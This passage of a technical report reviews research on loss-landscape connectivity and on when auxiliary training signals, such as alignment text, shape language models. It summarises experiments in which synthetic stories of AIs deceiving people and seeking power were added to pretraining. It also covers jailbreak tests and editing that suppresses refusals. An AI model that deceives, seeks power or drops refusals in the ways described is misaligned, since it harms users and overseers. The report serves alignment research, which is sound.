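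With two objectives, the barrier also depends on which loss goes into the formula, because the target loss can be flat along a line where the auxiliary loss is steep. A convex loss never has a positive barrier. In the earlier example with two separate valleys, the barrier between the two minima is about 0.25.

### Runs that share their early training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) use the barrier to test how much random noise affects where training ends. They train a network up to some step, make two copies, and finish training the copies with different data orders and image augmentations. The network is stable at that step if no barrier separates the finished copies. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision networks become stable early in training, and copies made after that point end in the same linearly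 connected region.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment on image classifiers, including a 110-layer one. The average loss along the line falls as the shared phase gets longer, and the shared phase can be short compared with the whole run.

Both copies train on the same objective, so the experiment shows when noise stops affecting the region a run ends in. A later change of objective might still move the run elsewhere. But if early training determines the region, an annealed auxiliary objective has its largest weight when it can most affect the outcome.

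Training also doesn't necessarily move freely along a line of constant low loss. *Entropic Confinement* argues that entropic barriers divide low-loss regions into parts that effectively confine a run. Noisy training tends to drift towards flatter regions, so a stretch of higher curvature can impede a run even where the loss is low.

### Joint and sequential training after a shared first task

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) ran the closest landscape test of the annealing question in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*. They trained a network on one task, then continued from the same parameters to produce a sequential model, trained only on the second task, and a joint model, trained on both tasks together.

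They did this with two series of five tasks. In rotated MNIST, every task uses the same handwritten digits turned by a different angle, with 22.5° between tasks. In split CIFAR-100, every task has five new classes of photograph. The results for the first two tasks were as follows:

| Line between | Loss measured on | Along the line |
|---|---|---|
| First-task model and joint model | First task | Stays low |
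| First-task model and sequential model | First task | Rises |
| Sequential model and joint model | Second task | Stays low |

In this report's terms, the first task is the auxiliary objective and the second is the target. The sequential model comes from an abrupt switch between them, and the joint model comes from a permanent mixture. Both models lie in the same low-loss region of the target, but the sequential model does much worse on the auxiliary, which it has largely forgotten. This resembles the linear example in which the target's minima form a line.

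If the resemblance holds, annealing the first task's weight to zero after joint training might leave the model roughly where it was, because the target loss there is already low. The annealed model would then match the abruptly switched model's target loss while keeping a skill that the switched model had lost. This is an inference from the geometry of the loss landscape, since Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't run that schedule or train a model on the second task alone from the start.

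Distance between parameters would have given the wrong answer. After five tasks, the sequential model was closer to the first-task model than the joint model was, despite having forgotten the first task. What matters is the direction of the move. For a small move $d$ away from the first-task model, the first-task loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\, d^{\top} H\, d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated the 50 most sharply curved directions on rotated MNIST. The move to the sequential model lay largely within them, while the move to the joint model was almost perpendicular to all of them. When they trained for 20 epochs per task instead of 5, both moves avoided the sharp directions at the start, yet the sequential model still forgot. The loss must have curved upwards further along the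 line, where the formula no longer holds.

The flat lines depend on conditions that a change of objective may not meet. When joint training began from a different initialisation, a barrier appeared on split CIFAR-100, but the connection survived on MNIST. In another test, the first task was to classify digits and the second was to classify clothing. Adding noise to the clothing images, or assigning random labels to some of them, gradually separated the joint model from the sequential one. Imitation and reward may share less structure than two rotations of the same digits, so the result may not carry over.

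Mirzadeh and colleagues then turned the finding into a training method, Mode Connectivity SGD. With $w_1$ as the first-task model and $w_2$ as the sequential model, it looks for parameters $w$ that have flat lines to both:

$$\min_w \int_0^1 \Big[L_1\big(w_1+\alpha(w-w_1)\big) + L_2\big(w_2+\alpha(w-w_2)\big)\Big]\,d\alpha.$$

Five points on each line are enough to approximate the integral, and a small store of old examples replaces the first task's data. After 20 split CIFAR-100 tasks, the method's average accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 40.4% for plain sequential training and 68.8% for joint training. On rotated MNIST, the figures were 82.3%, 46.3% and 89.8%. The old examples stay in the loss until training ends, so the method is a permanent mixture of old and new objectives.

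Even plain replay of a few old examples can keep a run in the first task's low-loss region. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) stored 50 to 100 examples per task and mixed them into later batches. The run first moved towards the solution it would have reached without replay, then turned and followed the edge of the region where loss on the stored examples was low. It stopped near that edge, where loss was higher on new first-task examples than on the stored ones.

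### Fine-tuning that leaves an old cue in place

A low target loss can hide a habit that the model learned in an earlier phase. To plant such a habit, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs in a position that indicated the correct class. Networks learned to use the box because that was easier than recognising the object. Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without the box.

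They tested the results on four versions of the test images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds, for networks that had originally trained with the box in 60% of images:

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in random position | Different object, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
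| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The last column counts an answer as correct if it matches the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still followed the box in most cases, even when the picture showed something else. Accuracy on clean images did not reveal this, because all three methods scored within two points of each other.

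The fine-tuning data contained no boxes, so fine-tuning never penalised the network for using them. The result therefore applies most directly to habits that the target data never triggers. It doesn't show that a habit would survive target data that penalised it.

The learning rate again mattered. When 90% of the original images had the box, the medium rate reduced the last score to 46.6%, while the small rate left it at 90.7%. In related experiments with 100 epochs of fine-tuning, a large rate produced a barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned networks ignored the box. At small and medium rates, the two networks usually stayed linearly connected and both used the box. Lubana and colleagues warn that a large rate can also destroy useful features, which defeats the purpose of starting from a pretrained model.

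Connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately creates a loss barrier between the original network and the fine-tuned one. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. One raises the loss, up to a set level, along the line between the two networks, and the other makes the internal representations of images with and without the box similar. The method requires examples that still contain the box, so developers would have to know which habit they wanted to remove.

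### Classifiers that differ only in their seed

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still end up in separate regions of the loss landscape. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained text model, that differed only in random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a small output layer.

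One task was to judge whether a first sentence implies a second. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the sentences share words, but that shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog." Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic set of such pairs to see which models relied on the shortcut. They took the five best and five worst models on this set and measured the ordinary task's loss along straight lines between the models' weights. The loss stayed low between models in the same group but rose to a barrier between models from different groups.

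The researchers sorted all the models into clusters using a stricter measure called the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. It detects a hill between two dips even if the hill is lower than the ends. Models in one cluster relied on shared words regardless of order, while those in the other used shortcuts based on sentence structure. Models also formed clusters with different behaviour on paraphrase and grammar tasks.

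More training didn't reliably merge the clusters. In the paraphrase task, some models near the boundary drifted towards the cluster that generalised better, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Extending the final phase of an annealed run may likewise fail to move a model out of a cluster it entered early. The evidence is indirect, since the seed determined the cluster here and the objective was the same throughout.

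### When a missing path is evidence of a difference

Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both unaffected. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two models, even after allowing for the architecture's symmetries, the models are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks.

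The condition about symmetries is essential, as a network with two hidden units can show. Its output is

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0, b_1x) + a_2\max(0, b_2x).$$

If the first unit has $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and the second has $a_2 = b_2 = -1$, then $f(x) = x$. Swapping the units changes all four parameters but not the function. Halfway between the two versions, however, every parameter is zero, and so is the output. With the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-x)^2$ on inputs of 1 and −1, the barrier between these functionally identical models is ½.

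Researchers therefore align two models before drawing the line, using only transformations that leave their outputs unchanged. Reordering units is enough for some simple networks, but transformers have more symmetries, including rotations of the internal representation that passes from layer to layer. Theus and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from different starting points and searched for the alignment that gave the lowest loss between them:

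| Alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned, with reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations as well | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the apparent separation came from how the networks stored their functions. The remaining 0.41 may reflect a difference between the models, or the search may have missed a better alignment. Even the simpler problem of matching units by their weights has no known efficient exact solution.

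Symmetries are less likely to explain the text-classifier clusters, since all the BERT models began with the same pretrained units in the same order. When Lubana and colleagues reordered units in their networks, barriers remained between the networks that used the box and those that didn't. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small changes grow during training, found that barriers were associated with differences in internal representations in both vision and BERT models. Barriers had no such consistent relationship with distance between parameters.

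The optimiser can also determine which region a run reaches. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimiser that controls the overall size of each weight matrix differently. They constructed a dataset and a network with two hidden units for which the two optimisers' solutions lie in separate regions of zero loss. Every path between these regions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, each optimiser's set of solutions is connected, but the sets for different optimisers may or may not touch.

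An experiment that changes the optimiser along with the objective could therefore find a barrier that the change of objective did not cause. A fair test would measure the target-loss barrier between an annealed model and a fixed-objective model, and compare it with the barrier between two fixed-objective models that differ only in seed. All runs should use the same optimiser and, where possible, start from the same parameters.

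### When a low-loss path joins different models

A low barrier in such a test would not settle the question. In the two-parameter linear example, the endpoints of the three schedules have no barrier between them but give different predictions on new inputs. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear systems, where a line of solutions connects any two solutions, even if the two use different features of the input.

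Curved paths are even less informative. Nearly every pair of models has a low-loss curve between them, so these curves can't reveal which pairs are alike. Lubana and colleagues show that, with enough parameters, a low-loss path always exists between two minima, even if the models rely on completely different features. They found simple low-loss curves between networks that used the box and networks that didn't. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) has since reported low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images with captions.

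Experiments on language models gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on five text collections. For pairs trained with the same optimiser, the loss barrier on a straight line between the aligned models was between 0.18 and 0.45. Adding one learned bend to the line reduced the barrier to 0.06 or less. They also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model by a bent path. Loss was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and no higher than 3.55 at the points they tested in between. Along the same path, a measure of how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength across directions rose from 60.6 to 139.9.

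In their tests on text collections that the models hadn't trained on, models partway along this kind of path had lower loss than a straight-line average of the two ends would predict, while loss on the training collection showed only a small barrier. Juneja and colleagues saw something similar when they averaged text classifiers that shared the word-overlap shortcut. The averaged models had clearly lower loss on the diagnostic set than either end, though their accuracy didn't always improve. A connected region can therefore contain models that generalise better than the ones training finds.

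### From model averaging to path dependence in fine-tuning

Developers sometimes fine-tune a pretrained model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights, a method called model souping. The average is a point between the separate models, so souping can work only if the loss at that point is low. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, Kirk (2023) uses this to predict when fine-tuning depends on chance details such as data order.

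Kirk infers linear connectivity from successful averaging, similar mechanisms from linear connectivity, and low path dependence from similar mechanisms. Averaging works well for fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and T5, which both had long pretraining. BERT had much less pretraining, and its fine-tuned versions often have loss barriers between them. Kirk suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it.

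He expected fine-tuning the largest language models of 2023 to be path dependent, with different runs generalising differently, as happens with BERT. These models saw their data only about once and stopped training far from convergence. He thought smaller models trained for longer, such as LLaMA, might give more consistent results.

The weakest step is inferring similar mechanisms from connectivity. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that models with similar mechanisms are linearly connected, and they explicitly allow connected models to use different mechanisms. Kirk reads them as showing the converse, that linearly connected vision models use similar mechanisms. The two properties do occur together in many of their experiments, so connectivity may still be a useful clue.

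Some evidence also goes against the claim about pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* tested fine-tuning after different amounts of pretraining in BERT models and in OLMo, an open family of language models. In both, more pretraining did not necessarily make fine-tuning more stable. Kirk's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa can't isolate the effect of pretraining length, because the two models also differ in their data.

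A commenter asked whether enough pretraining could bring a model to a point after which no amount of fine-tuning would move it out of its region. Kirk replied that such a point probably exists for small learning rates. A very large learning rate could always move the model out, in the extreme case by effectively resetting it to a random start, but anyone who wants to use the pretrained model would normally avoid that.

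Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned language models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. The average barrier between pairs of models grew steadily with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the length that gave the best validation loss. They suggest that the adapters' limited capacity kept the models in the pretrained model's region of the loss landscape.

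Averaging could fail to preserve behaviour even when the barrier between models was moderate. Kozodoi and colleagues averaged all five 4-billion-parameter models, and the averaged model refused 25.5% of harmful requests when each model had trained for its best length, but only 6% when each had trained five times as long. These models had trained on different tasks, so their barriers can't be compared directly with those between runs that finish on the same objective.

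Kirk uses "path dependence" to mean dependence on seeds and data order, with pretraining held fixed. Such runs can agree with each other even when the earlier objective has a lasting effect. Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned networks, for example, consistently kept following the box. Kirk also notes that a path-independent process may not be on a good path, and that developers would then have less ability to change it.

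## Pretraining experiments that vary when a signal is introduced

Several research groups have included text meant to shape a language model's behaviour in its pretraining data, and varied when that text first appears. Some models are trained on it from the start and others only near the end, and all then go through the same later training. The effects of early exposure tend to survive later training better, while late exposure tends to have a larger effect on models tested right after pretraining. Both tendencies have exceptions, and few of the experiments gave the early and late models the same amount of added text.

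These experiments are relevant to annealed objectives because changing a data source's share of the tokens changes its weight in the loss. A schedule for adding text therefore sets the mixture weights over time, and the loss on the added text is the auxiliary objective.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early comparison of this kind with models of 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text, and a marker in front of the sentence labelled it good or bad. At test time, the model generated text after the "good" marker. Models trained with the markers throughout pretraining produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for models trained with them only in the last half and 0.0023 for models trained with them only in the last tenth. But the first group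 was also trained on two to ten times as many labelled tokens, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback, so timing may have had little effect.

### The same text, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the amount equal. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles on matters such as honesty, privacy and manipulation. Another language model read about 10% of the pretraining documents and wrote a first-person reflection on each, based on those principles. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. Each reflection followed a special marker, and the rest of the document could not draw on it.

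At the larger of two scales, the models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. There were five versions:

| Model | Reflections in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | None |
| Filtered | None, and no loss on harmful documents |
| Throughout | Spread across the whole run |
| Late | Only during the final learning-rate decay |
| Both | Throughout, then again during the decay |

The late model had already trained on the annotated documents without their reflections, so when the documents were repeated with reflections, its loss covered only the reflections. All five models then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations with answers written in the voice of the constitution. Comparing the throughout and late models is therefore close to a fair test of path dependence.

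In one test, the models had to pick the one action out of four that complied with the constitution. The throughout model scored 66.7%, the vanilla model scored 55.2%, and the late model did only slightly better than vanilla. A second test used moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added text, each with two options. The throughout model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the vanilla model, while the late model showed no improvement.

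Results differed for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Every model trained on reflections resisted them better than the vanilla and filtered models, and the late model did at least as well as the throughout model. Among the dilemmas, those about whether an AI should accept correction by humans were an exception, because the vanilla model made the fewest risky choices on them.

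The advantage of the throughout model over the late one grew with scale on some tests:

| Test | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 points | about 19 points |
| Constitution, hard questions | about 7 points | about 14 points |
| Constitution, all questions | about 9 points | similar |
| Jailbreaks | late equal or slightly better | late equal or slightly better |

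Two scales are too few to establish a trend, especially because model size and training length changed together. The small models also scored only 26% to 37% on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%. It is hard to tell from scores this low what the models learned and when.

There are fewer independent pretraining runs than models. The late model continues from a vanilla checkpoint, and the model with both exposures continues from a throughout checkpoint. The split on values therefore coincides with the split between two pretraining runs, which Minder and colleagues did not repeat with other seeds. The filtered model came from a third run and behaved much like the vanilla one, which makes it less likely that the split on values arose by chance.

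Learning-rate decay is a second complication. The throughout model was trained on about nine-tenths of its reflections before the decay began, while the late model was trained on all of its reflections during the decay. The smaller updates may partly explain the late model's weakness on values, but they can't fully explain it, since they were enough to make the model resistant to jailbreaks. The late stage also ran for about 73,000 steps instead of the usual 25,000, because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence.

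Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, kept the amount of data constant in a simpler experiment with no alignment content. They trained models of 135 million parameters on a collection of text about music exactly once, with some of the text in pretraining and the rest in a dedicated music stage afterwards. They then trained every model on chemistry. Models that saw more of the music text in pretraining were worse at music right after the music stage, but they forgot less during the chemistry training and were better at music by the end.

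### Tests before and after post-training

In the reflection experiment, the throughout model had only a slight advantage over the vanilla model when pretraining ended. It scored 52.1% on the constitution questions against the vanilla model's 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and led by 2.8 points on the dilemmas. After identical fine-tuning, the gaps grew to 11.5 and 18.2 points, respectively. The prompts differed before and after fine-tuning, so only the gaps are comparable, not the scores. As with Kim's rescaled transformers, models that looked similar at the start of the shared final phase ended up very different.

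The widening depended on the fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts instead of the rewritten ones, the extra benefit on the dilemmas did not appear. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining. They also tested removing every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The vanilla model never cited the missing articles, but the throughout model still cited them at 21% of its usual rate, on average, so its knowledge of them can only have come from pretraining.

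Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found larger effects from late data in base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining but not started post-training. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, plus 50 billion in midtraining. The added text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one set the AI behaved well, and in the other it deceived people, sought power or otherwise misbehaved. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned of two options:

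| Added text | When it appeared | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AIs | Extra stage after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AIs | Extra stage after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

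In the base models, the text changed the answers more the later it was introduced. Post-training (SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers) undid much of this effect. Among the models given aligned text, post-training raised the misalignment rate by 4 points in the model given the text throughout, 18 in the one given it in midtraining and 14 in the one given it last. The model given the text throughout went from the highest misalignment rate of the three to the lowest, though it was only 2 points below the model given the text last.

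That small lead depended on the training corpus and the system prompt. When Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment on a corpus from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, the model with the extra stage came out ahead, at 11.9% against 15.6%. A system prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest reversed the order again. The models given synthetic text throughout training received 5.5 billion tokens of it, while the others received 0.5 billion at the very end, so the small late dose achieved nearly as much as eleven times the amount spread over the whole run.

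Late exposure to misaligned text left models clearly more misaligned after post-training than the model with no added text, but exposure throughout training left them less misaligned, at 26.9% against 34.9%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily steer a model away from bad behaviour it knows well. They have no explanation for why the model exposed throughout became markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, when the share of misaligned text in its data had not changed. Each setting had only one run, so the benefit of exposure throughout training may not be real. If it is, an early signal can last and still push the final model in the opposite direction from its content.

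### Separating timing from amount

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more finely. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, at first using only text that a filter had judged safe. Once the safety interventions started, the mix also included harmful documents rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In one version, a special tag also marked harmful text.

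The interventions started 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the way through pretraining. The 100% run never reaches the interventions, so it is a control with safe text only and doesn't test very late exposure. The harmful tag also made possible a second way of generating text, SafeBeam, which drafts several continuations in parallel and drops those most likely to lead to the tag.

| Test | Safest or clearest results from a start at |
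|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction tuning, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After further training on school mathematics, ordinary sampling | about 20% |
| The same three stages with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Jailbreaks optimised against each model, with SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |
| Separation of safe and harmful text in the model's internal representations | 0% |

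The safe-only control was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, so withholding harmful material worked less well than explaining it. The best starting point depended on how the model generated text and what the test measured. SafeBeam gained from the longest exposure to the tag, possibly because it relies on the model recognising harmful text. Even with SafeBeam, a later start worked better against optimised jailbreaks.

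Starting the intervention later also means the model gets less of it. Starting at 0% keeps it in the mix for all 600 billion tokens, starting at 20% for 480 billion and starting at 60% for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That result rules out more always being better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. To separate timing from amount, they would have to keep the number of intervention tokens fixed and move them to different parts of the run.

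In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them, again using specialist text instead of alignment data. They trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with or without a small share of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, and then fine-tuned it on the same specialist text. Early exposure lowered the final error by 0.8% to 2.0%, depending on the subject. The models without early exposure saw the specialist text fewer times overall, but fine-tuning could repeat it until their error on unseen text stopped falling, so more passes at the end would not have closed the gap.

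Those results used 300 million tokens of specialist text. When the collection was only 30 million tokens of music, a model that saw it just in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, as 1% of the data, did better after fine-tuning than any model that saw it throughout. Baek and colleagues blame overfitting, because the long runs repeated a small collection too often. Yet the model trained throughout on the smallest share of music, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, saw the same amount as the late model: 200 million tokens, or nearly seven passes through the collection. Repetition alone therefore can't explain why the late model did better than that one. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case where late exposure led to better results after further training than an equal amount of exposure that began early, though the further training was on the same subject.

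### How an early signal can outlast later training

In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every model on the music text until it stopped improving, so that models with and without early exposure reached almost the same error. After the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less of the music. They had therefore learned the music differently, in a way that the test before the chemistry training did not detect.

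Their explanation uses a linear network with two layers, in which a feature's strength is the product of two parameters. A version with a single feature shows the main step. Let the model be $f(x) = abx$ and let the correct answer be $x$. With $a$ and $b$ equal and $s = ab$, gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac12(s-1)^2$ gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s).$$

A feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so one that starts very weak grows slowly and one that starts at exactly zero never grows. Zero is a stationary point of the loss but not a minimum, so the result for losses with a single stationary point doesn't apply. After 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, a feature that started at a millionth of full strength has reached only 0.3%, while one that early exposure had raised to 1% has reached 97%.

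In the full model, the music data uses some features shared with general text and chemistry, and others specific to music. Ordinary pretraining never develops the music-specific features, so the music stage must reduce its error by altering the shared ones, which chemistry training then changes again. With early exposure to music data, the music-specific features already exist, and the music stage can build on them. Chemistry inputs don't activate those features, so their gradient is zero during chemistry training, which leaves what the model learned in them unchanged.

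The argument depends on later data leaving the early features intact, which doesn't always happen with alignment behaviour. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model got worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but the throughout model kept its lead. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, and early exposure gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety conversations restored resistance to these requests in every model. Editing the models to suppress refusals likewise destroyed their resistance to jailbreaks but left much of the throughout model's lead on values.

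### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when each group ran its tests. Late exposure does better when models are tested straight after the added text, as in the base models of Tice and colleagues and the music stage of Feng and colleagues. Further training removes part of that advantage. This would be expected if recent data has a large but shallow effect. That explanation doesn't account for the jailbreak results, where the effect of late reflections held up well through SFT. The SFT data contained refusals of harmful requests, so the late reflections and the fine-tuning may have reinforced each other.

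Unequal amounts of data do not fully explain these results. In the work of Tice and colleagues, the late models saw far less synthetic text but still changed more at first, so matching the amounts would probably have widened the late advantage in base models. It might also have erased the throughout model's narrow lead after post-training. The early advantage is still hard to dismiss as a matter of quantity, because the two experiments that matched the amounts most deliberately, on reflections and on music, both found that early exposure lasted better on at least some measures.

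Scale does not explain the conflicting results on alignment data well. The advantage of adding text early, as measured on values, grew between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion, text added at the very end did almost as well as text added throughout. The form of the text may matter more. Tice and colleagues used documents about how AIs behave, many of them matched to the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues used first-person reflections on ordinary documents. At the small scale, Minder and colleagues also tried third-person reflections, which did little to improve constitution following even when added from the start of pretraining.

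Post-training also differed. The reflection models were fine-tuned on answers in the same voice, and much of the early advantage appeared only then. In the post-training data used by Tice and colleagues, less than a tenth of the examples were about safety. Those examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the tests concerned deception and power-seeking. If an early signal needs matching post-training to show its full effect, this mismatch could have hidden some of the effect in their models. This is a guess, because nobody has tested both kinds of text with both kinds of post-training.

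### What carries over to annealed losses

These experiments vary when the auxiliary weight rises but not how it falls, which matters for an annealed objective. In every comparison, the models with early exposure kept receiving the added text until pretraining ended, so no experiment tested fading it out and then continuing with ordinary pretraining. The weight drops abruptly, and only when post-training begins. Even then, the reflection experiment doesn't fully remove the signal, because the fine-tuning answers express the same constitution.

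The shared final phase was also short, with about 2.7 billion tokens of reflections followed by about 76 million tokens of SFT answers. An effect that survives so little training could be permanent or fading slowly. The chemistry experiments are a better test of whether later training removes an effect, since nothing in them reinforces what the model learned earlier, but they were also brief compared with pretraining.

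A more serious limit is that both parts of the loss train the model to predict existing text. The model can learn web text and reflections together because the marker indicates which to produce. Reward and imitation, however, can favor different answers to the same question, and then no parameters satisfy both. In that case, training on the target alone would directly oppose what the auxiliary objective had taught, and the early signal might disappear much faster than it does here. With reward, the model also trains on its own answers, so its training data changes as it learns, unlike a fixed collection of documents.

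The auxiliary objective may have a lasting effect even if an annealed run scores the same as a fixed-objective run when the auxiliary weight reaches zero. In both the reflection and the music experiments, models scored equally on a comparison of this kind and then diverged under identical training.

A more direct experiment would use the same reflections but fade them out halfway through pretraining, continue on ordinary text at a full learning rate, and then decay the learning rate. Comparing that model with the vanilla one over several seeds would show whether the values persist through a long period of training without the reflections. The experiment would be informative about Hubinger's scheme only if the signal that fades out were a reward.

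## Combining imitation and reward in post-training

Reward training adds its own source of path dependence because the model is trained on answers it generates. An earlier imitation phase changes which answers the model generates, and therefore which ones the reward can reinforce. In language-model experiments, runs that ended with training on the same reward have reached different accuracy, and in one case equal accuracy but very different performance outside the training task. Most of these runs were too short to show whether the differences would last.

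### Answers the model never tries

In imitation, every example answer pulls on the model, however unlikely the model considers it. In RL, an answer has an effect only if the model happens to write it. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, describe how this works in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used RL algorithm for language models. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

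$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight. If imitation has raised its success rate to 20%, the chance is 83%.

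Rare answers would be a problem even without sampling noise. Take two possible answers, one correct with probability $p$, and the same softmax model as in the earlier three-answer example. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)^2 \ \text{ for imitation}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2 \ \text{ for reward}.$$

When $p$ is small, the extra factor of $p$ makes the difference, since reward acts on the correct answer only as often as the model writes it. The time needed to reach $p = 0.5$ is:

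| Starting $p$ | Imitating the correct answer | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 506 |

Training on reward can also make the best answer rarer before making it common. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and start with probabilities 0.001, 0.5 and 0.499. The second answer quickly takes probability from both of the others, so by the time the third has fallen to 1%, the best has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. Exact gradient flow would still find the best answer eventually, but a run that samples eight answers at a time would now draw it in about one group in 600, and could easily end before learning it. If an imitation phase had already made the best answer common, training on the same reward would have led directly to it.

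*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical analysis with the same two stages. At first, the model mostly samples tokens it has already explored, and RL raises the probability of those with high reward while the probability of the best tokens stays flat. The model samples the best tokens and learns to prefer them only after long exploration. Reward training can therefore be strongly path-dependent at any practical length, even if its limit doesn't depend on the starting point.

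### DAgger and scheduled sampling

Two older methods also change the source of the training data gradually. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the first, DAgger, in 2011. It addresses a weakness of plain imitation, where the learner practises only in situations the expert reached. A learner that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in a 100-step task averages 0.1 wrong steps per attempt if it can recover immediately. If every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it averages about 5.

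DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in each situation, and trains on all the answers collected so far. At first the expert may also choose some of the actions, but its share of control falls to zero over successive rounds. *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (Li, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a later result showing that, for a fixed amount of data, the worst-case error of plain imitation grows with the square of the task's length. Using an interactive expert reduces this to linear growth, provided that mistakes are recoverable.

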